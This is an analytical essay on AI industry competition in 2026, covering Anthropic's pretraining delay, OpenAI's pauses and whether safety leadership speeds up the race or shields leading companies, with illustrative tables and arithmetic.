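The actual loss is probably smaller. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that Anthropic has not paused its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and already planned to spend the time on post-training. Outsiders can't rule this out. Another commenter thought a whistleblower would expose a fake pause. METR's staff inside Anthropic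 may also be able to see whether the company has moved the chips meant for pretraining to other capability work.

Anthropic moved more than 100 people from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to safety work, after moving dozens in earlier months. These moves are harder to dismiss because the staff can't do their old jobs while they work on safety, though the company could move them back.

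Anthropic's decision to pause general releases until it had better classifiers to detect misuse also delayed its products. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as referring to "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment".

### Google and the Chinese developers

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis. These release dates are poor evidence that Google is free riding on the restraint of OpenAI and Anthropic, because it had probably trained some of the models before Amodei's September essay. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The start date of Google's next large training run would be better evidence, but companies don't usually announce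 those dates.

No Chinese developer appears to have promised a similar delay. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, so a six-week pause would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. He would protect the lead by restricting China's access to chips, and Mowshowitz supports three bills on the subject. Such restrictions may make unilateral restraint safer for American companies, but they could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

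Nobody has publicly cited Anthropic's delay as a reason to speed up or spend less on safety. But the delay became public only on 30 November, and a competitor that wanted to exploit it would have no reason to say so. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public statements suggest each worries more about other companies free riding on its restraint. Pachocki said a company that slowed down alone could hand control of the technology's future to whoever did not. Both companies therefore want rules that cover everyone.

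### The five tests applied

1. Who moved first? OpenAI did on pausing training, and it was calling for a slowdown before Amodei's September essay. Anthropic is the first known to have delayed a major training run without an incident. The employees published their statement before either chief executive made a detailed proposal.

2. Does the content, or the competitor's stated reasons, point to the leader? In September it did, because Altman and Musk were responding directly to Amodei. OpenAI's principles of November owe more to its own chief scientist.

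3. What other causes were at work? The Hugging Face breach, pressure from employees and the growing use of AI in AI research affected several companies at once. OpenAI had security failures to fix whatever Anthropic did.

4. What did the practice cost? Anthropic's delay could cost it a large part of its lead. OpenAI's pauses cost it several weeks of some of its work. Agreeing with Amodei on social media cost nothing, and that was the response that spread furthest.

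5. Did the company carry it out? OpenAI's pauses are over, and the company reports that it made changes to its security during them. Anthropic's delay lasts until at least January, and no outsider has publicly confirmed what its computing power is doing in the meantime.

### Whether leading on safety speeds up the race

The five tests don't measure one drawback of Amodei's strategy. A company that wants to influence the frontier has to stay close to it by building very capable models, and its competitors then respond to those models as well as to its safety practices.

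Critics made this objection long before 2026. They point out that Amodei helped lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3 before he co-founded Anthropic, and they argue that GPT-3 sped up the field without directly benefiting safety. They also distrust the defence that somebody else would have built the same thing, because one more strong competitor can attract investment and show others that they can compete. Some people who accept that GPT-3 sped up the field still see an indirect benefit in having companies that worry about the risks among the leading developers.

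Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic in October 2026, and Amodei replied. Amodei returned to the subject in his November essay and admitted "a real tension" between influencing the field and accelerating it. He wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes but had also repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its record validated the strategy overall. Mowshowitz, who had written about the exchange with Calvin, thinks the record is mixed because Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has less choice than it seems to.

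In a footnote, Amodei adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz argues from this that a company able to raise its competitors' safety standards from second place doesn't need to accelerate the field by taking first. He also thinks the "top" Anthropic is racing towards is badly inadequate, in which case drawing others into the safety race doesn't justify drawing them into the capabilities race too.

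Anthropic's history gives some support to Mowshowitz's point. In 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was generally stronger than Anthropic's models, Anthropic's scaling policy probably influenced the frameworks of two competitors. In April 2026, when Anthropic had the strongest hacking model, Altman mocked its decision to withhold it. A scaling policy was far easier to copy than a decision to withhold a model, so the comparison isn't a fair test, but it gives no sign that being ahead gained Anthropic much more influence.

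A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic with a calculation. If Anthropic's leaders think that AI has an 80% chance of going well when they build it quickly, but only a 60% chance when somebody else does, they would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. But the leaders of every company can believe this about themselves. If three companies each think they are the safest, all three will keep racing, even though at least two of them are wrong.

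### Whether restraint protects the leaders

Amodei's critics also accuse him of self-interest. Trent writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's September essay "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", a barrier that protects established companies from competition. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry can't be trusted to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race whose pace it wanted to set. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such offering on record. OpenAI had said in September that it was holding off on going public that year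 while it continued its safety work.

Whether a slowdown helps the leader depends on its form. Suppose company A is 12 weeks ahead of company B, and both would otherwise advance at the same speed:

| Form of slowdown | How long B needs to reach A's present level | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A alone stops for 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Both work at half speed | 24 weeks | 24 weeks at the new speed |
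| Nobody may pass A's present level | 12 weeks | None |

The charge fits a common speed limit best, because the limit doubles the time that A stays ahead. It doesn't fit Anthropic's unilateral delay, which helps its competitors. A fixed limit on capability would also help competitors close enough to reach it. Reece observes that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman focus on how much smarter than people it should become. Each emphasis would suit its company's position if Anthropic is ahead, though the contrast isn't complete. Amodei would rather block models that lack adequate safeguards than limit research computing power, and OpenAI's limits would rise over time.

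Any of these rules could still hurt new companies if compliance were expensive, because a large company can spread the cost of testing and audits over more customers. That is a reason to apply the rules only to the most capable models and to have someone other than the leading companies write them.

### Measuring acceleration against influence

Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% if Anthropic did not exist, and that by speeding up the race it raises this to 23%. Its influence on safety then has to remove at least 13% of the higher risk to make up for the acceleration:

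```
influence removes 10%:  23% × 0.90 = 20.7%   (worse than without Anthropic)
influence removes 20%:  23% × 0.80 = 18.4%   (better than without Anthropic)
```

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The best evidence of acceleration would be competitors' internal schedules and budgets from before and after an Anthropic release. If OpenAI brought forward a training run because of a new Claude model, its planning documents should show that. Investors' records could show whether Anthropic's success led them to fund other developers, or whether the money invested in Anthropic would otherwise have gone to those developers.

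Anthropic's delay until January is a small natural experiment. If OpenAI and Google postpone their own runs, Anthropic's pace has probably been influencing theirs. If they keep to their schedules, the delay will have slowed only Anthropic, and its effect on the frontier will depend on how far ahead Anthropic was. Public benchmarks are unlikely to show that effect. Epoch AI's estimate of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend in hacking ability had a confidence interval ten months wide, so a six-week shift would be undetectable.

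Evidence of influence should be easier to collect. Amodei could name the practices that recruits cited, say how many cited each one and when, and list what the companies they turned down did next. Former employees of those companies could say whether their managers discussed the recruits' reasons when deciding what to do.
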